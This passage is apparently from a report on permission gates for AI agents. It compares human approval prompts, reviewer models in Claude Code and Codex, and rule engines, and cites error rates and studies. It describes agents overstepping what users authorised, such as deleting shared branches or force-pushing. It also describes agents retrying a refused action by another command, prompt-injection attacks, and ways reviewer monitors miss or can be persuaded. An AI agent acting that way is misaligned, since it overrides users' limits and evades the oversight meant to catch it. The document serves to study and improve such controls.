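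Neither document is a standard. The Execution Grant profile is a September 2026 preprint from Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology. Its program covers only financial transfers, and Wu and colleagues do not present it as ready for real payments. The Action Evidence Boundary, like Schrock's draft on evidence chains, is an Internet-Draft submitted by an individual. The version of 31 August 2026 expires on 4 March 2027, and the Internet Engineering Task Force asks people to cite such drafts only as "work in progress". Schrock's own team has written software for the Action Evidence Boundary, but the tests so far cover only part of its requirements.

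## Approval by human or model judgement

When no rule covers a request, either the user or a reviewer model has to judge what the user meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

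Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex both offer a choice of reviewer. Anthropic's *Permission modes* and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describe the respective arrangements.

| Reviewer | What the reviewer sees | Possible answers | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | A prompt with the proposed command | Allow, refuse, or stop asking about such commands | The action does not run |
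| Claude Code's reviewer model | The user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls | Allow or block | The agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way |
| Codex's reviewer model | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, its tool calls with their results, and the exact request | Approve or deny, with a reason | The agent must find a materially safer way or ask the user |

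*Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, recommends distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. Otherwise, after a user refuses a deletion, the agent may soon attempt the same deletion with a different command.

### Approval fatigue

People who answer many permission prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39 percent of prompts that asked them to approve a plan instead of a single action.

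A high approval rate does not by itself show poor review. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 10 and approves 99 percent. A reviewer who refuses 10 requests at random also approves 99 percent, but will probably approve all 10 dangerous ones. To tell the two apart, a company has to know how many dangerous requests each reviewer stopped.

The 39 percent figure calls for similar caution, since a developer may reject a plan only because she prefers another design. But it does suggest that people are willing to disagree with an agent when they have a whole plan to consider.

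The ways people avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it writes.

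### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's August study measured how often people stop a dangerous command. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, but approving it did not run anything dangerous.

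The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's reviewer model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The published totals and overlaps give the full breakdown:

| | Model blocked | Model allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the model's would therefore have stopped only six more commands. The testers also did worse in longer sessions, blocking about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The model's rate did not change with session length.

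The 13.6 percent may understate how well developers protect their own systems, since testers lose nothing when a database in a test environment is deleted. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the model would have blocked in these sessions, so the model's score may partly reflect excessive caution. Even so, the gap between 143 and 937 is too large to dismiss.

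Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the reviewer model. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

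Anthropic calls its version of model review "auto mode". It released a preview on 24 March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and began making it the default in August. Each action goes through these steps:

1. Fixed rules come first. A matching rule allows the action, blocks it or sends it to the user. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
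2. If no rule settles the matter, Claude Code allows actions that only read, as well as edits to files in the project's folder. Some protected files are exceptions.
3. Almost everything else goes to the reviewer model. In the design Anthropic published in March, a quick first pass answers only yes or no and has instructions to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second pass reasons about the action before deciding.
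4. If the model blocks the action, the agent receives the reason, often just the name of the rule it broke, and can try something safer.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

The reviewer model does not read the agent's explanations, which might persuade it. It normally does not read the results of tool calls either, because a web page or file might contain instructions from an attacker. Without those results, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

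In Claude Code, a user can clear some blocks by giving specific permission in the conversation. To allow a "force push", which overwrites the shared history of a project's code, the user has to name the branch; "You can force-push" is not enough. The user can also prohibit an action by saying, for example, "don't push", but Claude Code condenses long conversations and may drop that message. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

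In March, Anthropic published error rates for an earlier version of the model:

| Stage | Safe actions blocked | Real overreaching actions allowed | Synthetic data leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column comes from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees and the last from 1,000 generated attempts to leak data. The 17 percent figure is based on only 52 real incidents, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 10 and 30 percent. The second pass removed most of the unnecessary blocks but let more dangerous actions through.

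In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one case, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, and the model treated this as permission for a force push. Anthropic considered auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

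Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has since attacked the system with synthetic examples, and Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve it. The share of attacks that the model missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to redirect the agent with malicious text succeeded under auto mode. However, only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the result is mostly evidence about the agents, not the reviewer.

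### Auto-review in Codex

Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can edit the project's files and run commands but cannot freely use the network or change files elsewhere. Actions that the sandbox permits need no review. Auto-review replaces the person who would otherwise answer requests to go outside the sandbox, such as contacting a blocked website or editing a file outside the project. It also reviews outside tool calls that require approval. It gives the agent no new permissions.

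Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer model | 720 |
| Approved by the model | 713 |
| Denied, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which the agent asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the agent would have stopped for a person 720 times instead of three. Trębacz and colleagues report that such stops fell by a factor of roughly 200 across OpenAI's internal use.

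In a March 2026 sample of requests that users had approved, OpenAI found that the model also approved 99.1 percent. The model would therefore rarely have interrupted work that a person let through. But if some of those users approved requests without reading them, the model's agreement with them is not a sign of good judgement.

Tests with dangerous actions are more informative. The measure is recall, the share of dangerous cases that the model denies:

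| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Overreach, such as unintended data transfers or irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Injected instructions to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| The hard version of MonitoringBench | 96.1% |

The first two tests used synthetic cases. The 99.3 percent recall also excludes destructive deletions and data tampering. Including them lowers recall to 90.2 percent, although Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional missed attacks too minor to block. In the MonitoringBench figure, a run counts as caught if the model would deny any action in it, which is easier than denying the harmful one.

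After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result by a workaround. Three consecutive denials, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer model checks it again and may still deny it.

Auto-review cannot stop harm that the sandbox permits, such as damage to the project's own files. In the Trajectory Labs test, which Anthropic commissioned, attacks succeeded 5.83 percent of the time against a Codex agent with Auto-review and 19.03 percent of the time against one with full access. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

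### When the request leaves the limits unstated

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode, which gave a much worse result. Auto mode allowed 81.0 percent of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95 percent confidence interval: 73.8 to 87.4 percent).

Their 128 requests covered routine operations work, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each request made the user's goal clear but was written to leave open the exact target, the extent of the change or the acceptable risk. Anthropic's 17 percent came from incidents in ordinary use, where such ambiguity is presumably less common, so the two figures measure performance on different kinds of work.

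Ji and colleagues also found that 36.8 percent of the agent's 253 changes were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. The reviewer model checked the other 160 and missed 70.3 percent of the actions that went too far, while blocking 31.9 percent of the legitimate ones. The unreviewed edits therefore explain only part of the high miss rate.

A follow-up study suggests that reviewer models also allow overreaching actions because the limits are often unstated. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. The three reviewer models allowed 54, 93 and 80 percent of overreaching actions, respectively. But 132 of the 143 overreaching actions broke limits that appeared in neither the request nor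 the results of earlier tool calls. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files. The benchmark's answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention this restriction.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, and had the models judge the same actions again:

| Reviewer model in | Overreach allowed, before → after | Legitimate actions blocked, before → after |
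|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

A stronger reviewer model did not make up for the missing sentence. With the stronger reviewer, Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more overreach. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give verdicts and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. He and Yu describe the same missing-information problem for database promotions. Asking the user who wrote the request has an advantage here, because she knows whose files she meant.

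Stating the limits helped the agents too. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an overreaching action. Real users are unlikely to state their limits as completely as Yang and colleagues, who took their sentences from the benchmark's answer key.

Some errors remained even with clear limits. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. It approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. A fixed rule blocking every action rated as poorly authorised would have stopped all 16.

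### Sending only the gaps to a model

A gate can also use a reviewer model only for cases its rules do not cover, as in *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026). Before the agent starts, a separate model reads the user's request and a trusted list of tools, then lists the calls the task needs. If the user asks to pay $100 to BillPay, the list of calls permits that payment once. An ordinary program then checks every call against this list, as in PAuth.

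The list may omit a legitimate step, such as searching a cloud drive before attaching a file to an email. In that case, ToolFence uses an isolated reviewer model to judge whether the request requires the step. If the model approves, ToolFence adds a narrow permission, the agent proposes the call again and the program checks it.

Li and colleagues compared this design with a model that judged every call. The attacks used malicious text in tool results or in the agent's stored memory.

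| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Model reviews per task | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% | 0 | 1.0× |
| Model judges every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 2.8 | 3.6× |
| Rules, with a model for the gaps | 5.1% | 44.3% | 0.9 | 1.8× |
| Rules without a model for the gaps | 4.8% | 35.8% | 0 | 1.5× |

The full system took half as long as judging every call and was at least as safe. Removing the model barely changed the number of successful attacks but left more legitimate tasks unfinished, so the model mainly served to recover steps that the list had left out. Checking the values in each call mattered most for safety, since 24.0 percent of attacks succeeded without those checks.

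These results come from tests with Llama 3.3 as the agent and GPT-4.1-mini as the reviewer, both now old models. A current reviewer model might do better at judging every call, but it would still add time. In another test with the same agent, ToolFence failed to stop 38.3 percent of attacks that unfolded over many steps. Some of these attacks made a harmful step look necessary to the task, so the reviewer granted permissions that were too broad.

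### What makes a person's approval informative

People may still approve actions that go beyond the user's request, even when fewer prompts give them more time for each. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action approved 40.3 percent of those seven.

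Another group first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each rule they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Their prompts fell from 18 to an average of 10.9, yet about 60 percent of the overreaching actions went through, nearly always because the person approved them. Asking less often can therefore fail to improve protection, but the groups' experiences differed in several ways, so the study does not show that fewer prompts made people less careful.

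A whole plan gives the reviewer more information than a single command. If a plan to reconcile invoices includes emailing the individual rows to an auditor, the reviewer can ask why the auditor needs them. The gate still has to check that the agent follows the plan.

The request also has to show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that prompts showing commands instead of their effects contributed to 31 of them. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, does not show what the script will do.

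*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, which runs each command in an isolated environment before a reviewer model decides whether to approve it. Caper records the files the command changes, the secrets it reads and the connections it attempts, and gives the model a short report. If the model refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. Network access stays off because Caper cannot take back data that has already been sent.

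In tasks that hid a harmful deletion or overwrite inside an ordinary-looking tool, 7.8 percent of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3 percent for each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1 percent of the matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Its reviewer was a model, but a person could use the same report.

For people, the best evidence comes from an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, whose invoice example shows how permitted steps can produce a forbidden result. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

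| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

With better information, people approved less than half as many unsafe requests, but they also approved fewer safe ones and took about twice as long. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain, because the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

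The reviewer needs enough knowledge to understand the request. Trębacz and colleagues list fatigue and lack of expertise among the reasons people approve commands without understanding the consequences. The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse, and the gate must treat no response as a refusal. A reviewer who is blamed for every delay but not for bad approvals has a strong reason to approve.

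In the database outage, a useful request would go to the database engineer on call. It would state that promoting standby-2 will lose about four seconds of orders, that the old primary is fenced, and that repairing the old primary would probably take another hour. The engineer could then question those estimates and decide to wait. A sales manager who receives only the promotion command could approve it just as quickly, but that approval would be almost no evidence that the promotion is a good idea.

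## Rules and judgement compared

A company can authorise its agent in advance to refund up to $200 for damaged goods, or it can have somebody decide whether each refund is reasonable. Legal theorists call the first approach a rule, like a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and the second a standard, like "drive safely".

### The cost of deciding in advance

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treats the choice between the two mainly as a question of cost. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the answers beforehand. Standards cost more to use, because people have to interpret them before acting and a judge has to interpret them afterwards. Rules therefore suit frequent, similar cases, and standards suit rare or varied ones.

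As an invented example, suppose an engineer needs 20 hours to write and test a rule for new database indexes, and a colleague needs 15 minutes to review one index. The rule saves as much time as it took to create after 80 indexes, or eight days if agents propose ten a day. With the same writing and review times, a rule for promoting a standby, which happens twice a year, would take 40 years to do so. It may still be worth having, because an engineer can write it at a quiet time, while a reviewer has to judge the promotion during an outage.

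Kaplow separates this question from how detailed the law is. A rule can be detailed, with a different refund limit for every product, and a reviewer can apply a standard crudely by approving everything under $50. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply when they can easily find out what the law requires. Similarly, an agent that can read the refund rule can collect the payment record before it asks for authorisation.

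Language models have made standards cheaper to apply and rules cheaper to write. A reviewer model can apply a standard in about a second. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a model to turn an airline's written policy into fixed rules, which took 40 calls and cost $1.02 on a leading commercial model. The choice between rules and standards therefore depends more on the mistakes each leads to than on cost.

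### Where a rule departs from its purpose

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explains why even carefully written rules go wrong. A rule can be over-inclusive, covering cases its purpose does not, or under-inclusive, missing cases its purpose does cover. A minimum driving age of 16, meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, excludes some 15-year-olds who would drive well and allows some adults who drive badly. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign keeps out a well-behaved guide dog but does not exclude bears. Schauer points out that a rule is only a rule of thumb if people set it aside whenever it is over- or under-inclusive.

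Rules for agents have both faults. The airline rules in *NOMOS* restrict what passengers with the cheapest tickets can change, although the written policy lets them change cabin if they keep their flights. When Yu and colleagues replayed the rules over recorded customer-service sessions that had ended well, one rule blocked 15 cabin changes, at least four of them wrongly.

Their banking rules were under-inclusive. The agent could pay only people the user had named or had dealt with before, which stopped every attempted payment to an attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the rule allowed the agent to send the payment the attacker had asked for to somebody in the account's history. With a different model as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and moved $41,250.

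A set of rules can perform well on average even when one of them is bad. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) checked its fixed gates one at a time. One was right all 161 times it blocked an action, while another was right only 5 percent of the time.

### The 150-case comparison

*VeriWeave Govern* compares rules with a model on 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law. A third concern public administration, a third company IT, and a third data protection and AI governance. Two people, each with experience in at least one of these fields, labelled every case without seeing each other's answers or any system's, and they agreed on all 150.

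The comparison included three rule engines: VeriWeave, AWS's Cedar, and the widely used Open Policy Agent. The model, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, received the facts of each case and summaries of the official sources.

| | The two people | Each rule engine | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 80 | 50 | 79 |
| Review | 20 | 50 | 24 |
| Deny | 50 | 50 | 47 |
| Agreement with the people | – | 80.0% | 97.3% |
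| Unneeded reviews | – | 30 | 1 |
| Reviews that should have been denials | – | 0 | 3 |
| False allows | – | 0 | 0 |

The gap of 17.3 percentage points is too large to attribute to chance (95 percent confidence interval: 10.7 to 24.7 points). Each rule engine made 30 errors, all of them unneeded reviews. The paper reports a "false-review rate" of 2.67 percent for the model, but that figure counts all four of the model's errors, only one of which was an unneeded review.

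The three rule engines ran equivalent versions of one policy, so their identical scores amount to one piece of evidence. Before the two annotators saw the cases, the developers had drafted their own labels, with 50 cases in each category. Those drafts differed from the final labels in 30 cases, and in all 30 the developers had chosen "review" where both annotators chose "allow". *VeriWeave Govern* describes the policy as deliberately more cautious than the annotators. The 30 errors therefore seem to reflect a disagreement between the developers and the annotators about how careful to be, and they provide little evidence about what rules can express. The developers could settle the disagreement by editing the policy.

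Fixed rules are not always this safe. A simpler set that checked only the request's attributes produced 14 false allows on the same cases.

The cases may also have been easy, since the two people agreed on all 150 and both rated their confidence at 4.87 out of 5 on average. GovernBench, which contains the paper's simulated attacks, did not include Gemma.

### How expensive a false allow has to be

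The rule engines sent 50 cases to people for review and the model sent 24, so using the model saves 26 reviews. Whether that reduction is worthwhile depends on how many actions the model would wrongly allow.

It made none in the 70 cases that called for review or denial. But if its true rate of false allows were *p*, the chance of seeing none in 70 cases would be (1 − *p*)⁷⁰, which is still 5 percent when

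*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/70) ≈ 4.2%.

The one-sided 95 percent bound on the false-allow rate is 4.2 percent, which would mean about 2.9 false allows in 70 cases. Assuming the rules make none, the model is sure to cost less overall only if 2.9 false allows cost less than 26 reviews, or one costs less than about nine. At 15 minutes each, nine reviews take two and a quarter hours. A mistaken $20 refund costs less than that much of a reviewer's time, but a deleted production database costs far more.

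The assumption favours the rules. Their observed rate of zero comes from the same 70 cases, so their true rate could also be as high as 4.2 percent. If the two rates were equal, the model would be the better choice at any price. An engineer can learn more about the rules by reading them, since a prohibition in the policy will apply every time, but reading them is a poor way to find a missing prohibition that nobody thought of.

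The model's three missed denials also add some risk, because a reviewer may approve them. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved 24.2 percent of unsafe requests even with the best screen. At that rate, reviewers would approve 0.7 of the three on average, and the break-even point would fall from about nine reviews to about seven.

The mix of requests makes a much bigger difference. Nearly half of the test cases called for review or denial. If only 10 in 1,000 did, and the error rates stayed the same, the rules would send about 371 safe requests to people for review, and the model would send about 12. At the upper bound of its false-allow rate, the model would make 0.42 false allows, so it would be the better choice unless one false allow was worse than about 860 reviews, or 215 hours of work. A company should redo this calculation with its own requests and test the model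 on many more than 70 dangerous ones, because the result depends heavily on the model's false-allow rate, which nobody has measured well.

### Differences that error counts leave out

Given the same request, records and policy, a rule always gives the same answer. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, had three models judge the same actions twice, first in batches of ten and then one at a time. Between 10 and 16 percent of the verdicts changed. The provider also answered 50 of one model's 112 batches with an older version than Yang had requested, and for 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field in the log.

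Versions of a reviewer model can perform very differently. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of 560 actions that it should have blocked and raised false alarms on 4 of 379 safe actions. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and raised 76 false alarms, though the conditions of the two tests differed somewhat. A company that uses a reviewer model should log which version made each decision and repeat its tests when the version changes.

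Consistency is a limited virtue, because applying a bad rule consistently repeats its errors every time. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based gate, warns that determinism "is not the same as correctness".

Rules also give more dependable explanations. VeriWeave can rerun the same rules to list the smallest changes that would alter a decision, such as removing a policy reference or sending secret data outside the company. A reviewer model can write a fluent reason for its verdict, but that reason may not be what produced the verdict.

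Rules work less well on new kinds of action. Yang tested the AgentTrust gate's 174 rules on cloud services and other areas they were not written for. The rules missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions (52.9 percent), compared with about 6 percent on the two sets of cases that the gate's developers had used to improve them. By default, the gate allows anything its rules do not recognise (*AgentTrust*, 2026). A gate that refuses unknown actions would have stopped those 46, but it would also stop harmless new ones.

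Persuasion has no effect on a rule, but an attacker who knows the rule's wording can disguise an action to get past it. AgentTrust rewrites disguised commands into plain ones before it applies its rules. Without this step, it missed 15.7 percent of dangerous actions on one benchmark, up from 6.4 percent. Rules that check typed fields, such as the recipient of a payment, are harder to evade through disguise. A reviewer model can be persuaded because it reads text that the attacker may have written. The one that Zhang and colleagues tested allowed at least 79 percent of unsafe actions.

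Rules are also much faster. In the 150-case comparison, Open Policy Agent took 1.89 milliseconds per decision and Gemma took 1.34 seconds, although they ran on different systems. A delay of about a second rarely matters for a refund, but in the database promotion a lag reading is valid for only two seconds, and the model would use two thirds of that time. Yu and colleagues also compared their rule-based gate with a model that checked every change an airline agent proposed. The agent completed about as many tasks either way, but the average session took 37.1 seconds with the model and 21.3 seconds with the rules.

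Upkeep is the main burden of rules, and having a model draft them does not remove it. Of the rules a model drafted for *NOMOS*, 37 percent of those for an airline and 13 percent of those for a shop could not work as written. One required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have started. Simple automatic checks caught such defects. Without them, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules would have been useless or harmful. A rule for a phone company passed all these checks, but by replaying old sessions, Yu and colleagues found that it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in sessions that had gone well.

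### Keeping to a rule that looks wrong

Schauer argues that following a rule can make sense even when it forbids a safe action, because whoever makes the exceptions will make mistakes too. A procedure that produces six mistakes in a thousand decisions is better than one that produces ten, even if one of the six is obviously a mistake. People also tend to overestimate their own judgement, so they may grant themselves too many exceptions. Reviewer models have a similar weakness, since most of the misses Anthropic examined came from assuming consent that the user had not given.

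This argument favours rules only where their mistakes, weighted by seriousness, are fewer than those of judgement, and someone has to measure both. Schauer accepts that the choice between rules and judgement depends on who is deciding and in what setting. On VeriWeave's cases, the rules made 30 mistakes and the model made four. In one benchmark, LeanGuard's rules blocked much of the legitimate work.

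Schauer's other argument is about who has the power to decide, so making the reviewer more accurate does not answer it. The US Congress might be able to improve the Constitution by rewriting it, but that would not give Congress the authority to do so. Similarly, a reviewer model may be right that a $210 refund is fair, but the head of finance set the limit at $200 and is accountable for it. She can let the model decide refunds of up to $250, but $250 then becomes the rule.

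Supporters of judgement can reply that cautious rules are less safe than they look, because unnecessary reviews take attention away from necessary ones. In the 150 cases, 30 of the 50 requests that the rules sent to people were harmless. Reviewing so many harmless requests encourages approval fatigue, and *VeriWeave Govern* warns that teams with too many reviews may bypass the gate or approve mechanically. The rules made no false allows, but people who approve mechanically could still let bad requests through.

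If reviewers keep approving the same kind of request, the company can write a rule that allows it and test the rule on past requests. This helps only with requests that recur, which are the ones that suit rules on Kaplow's account.

### Using both

Many systems set fixed limits with rules and leave the remaining decisions to judgement. This works best if the two make different mistakes. In Yang's tests, the rules missed 13.4 percent of dangerous actions and one model missed 10.5 percent. Only 1.3 percent were missed by both, close to the roughly 1.4 percent expected if their errors were independent. Two models that each missed 10.5 percent had more errors in common, with 5.2 percent of dangerous actions missed by both, compared with the 1.1 percent expected if their errors were independent.

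Yang turns such results into an equivalent number of independent checks. If two checks miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of dangerous actions, and both miss a share *P*, then

*n* = ln *P* / ln √(*p*₁*p*₂).

Using the rules and the model together gives the equivalent of about 2.1 checks, while using the two models together gives about 1.3. Pairing models from different companies was not clearly better than pairing models from the same company. A company that already has a reviewer model therefore probably gains more from adding a set of rules than from adding a second model.

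This has limits. No attacker adapted to the checks. The errors of the rules and the models also overlapped much more on risky commands collected by another team, where each missed most cases. Better rules do not always help either. An extra set of cloud rules reduced the rules' misses by a fifth but caught nothing that three models had all missed.

*AgentTrust* measures the drawbacks of combining rules with a model's judgement. It applies the rules first. If they do not block an action, a model also judges it, and the stricter verdict applies.

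| | Rules alone | Rules and model |
|---|---|---|
| First benchmark: dangerous actions missed, out of 129 | 7 | 1 |
| First benchmark: safe actions flagged, out of 133 | 3 | 12 |
| Second benchmark: dangerous actions missed, out of 344 | 22 | 1 |
| Second benchmark: safe actions flagged, out of 188 | 4 | 9 |

The model, DeepSeek-V3, dates from 2024, and a current one might raise fewer false alarms. In a small trial, consulting DeepSeek-V3 only when the rules were inconclusive kept about 80 percent of the reduction in misses but only about 30 percent of the extra false alarms.

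A model that can only make decisions stricter cannot reduce unneeded reviews, because it cannot release any of the requests that the rules send to people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which concerns agents that improve themselves, sets a sensible limit: "a mechanical rejection overrides an LLM approval, never the reverse." A gate can keep the rules' denials final and still let the model assess the requests that the rules send for review.

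Nobody has tested this, but VeriWeave's figures suggest what it might achieve. The rules correctly denied 50 cases and allowed 50, which would leave 50 for the model. The model recognised all 20 of those that needed a person, and would have released at least 29 of the other 30. People would then have seen 20 or 21 cases instead of 50. The model's three missed denials would not have mattered, because the rules had already denied those cases.

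The gate must take into account why a rule requires review. If the reason is that no other rule covers the request, a model can reasonably decide. If the company wants a named person to answer for every production deployment, a model's approval does not meet that requirement, however good the model's judgement is.

A rule can also use judgement as evidence. Suppose the shop has a model examine the customer's photograph and issue the evidence item "the headphones are visibly broken". The rule still requires the original payment record and limits the refund to $200. The model judges only the damage, and if a customer fools it with a picture of somebody else's headphones, the shop loses at most $200 on that refund. *ToolGuardian* supports a similar division, in which models help to interpret a policy that stays explicit and testable.

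The evidence can also be a number. In *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025), a model works out which tools a task needs, calculates their combined risk and estimates its own uncertainty. A fixed rule sends the request to a security officer if either number is above its threshold. This applies exact thresholds to estimates that may be inaccurate. A model that is confidently wrong will give a low uncertainty estimate, and an attacker's text might lower the risk score. As in Zhu and Wang's design, a score should be able to add a review when it is high but never remove a check when it is low.
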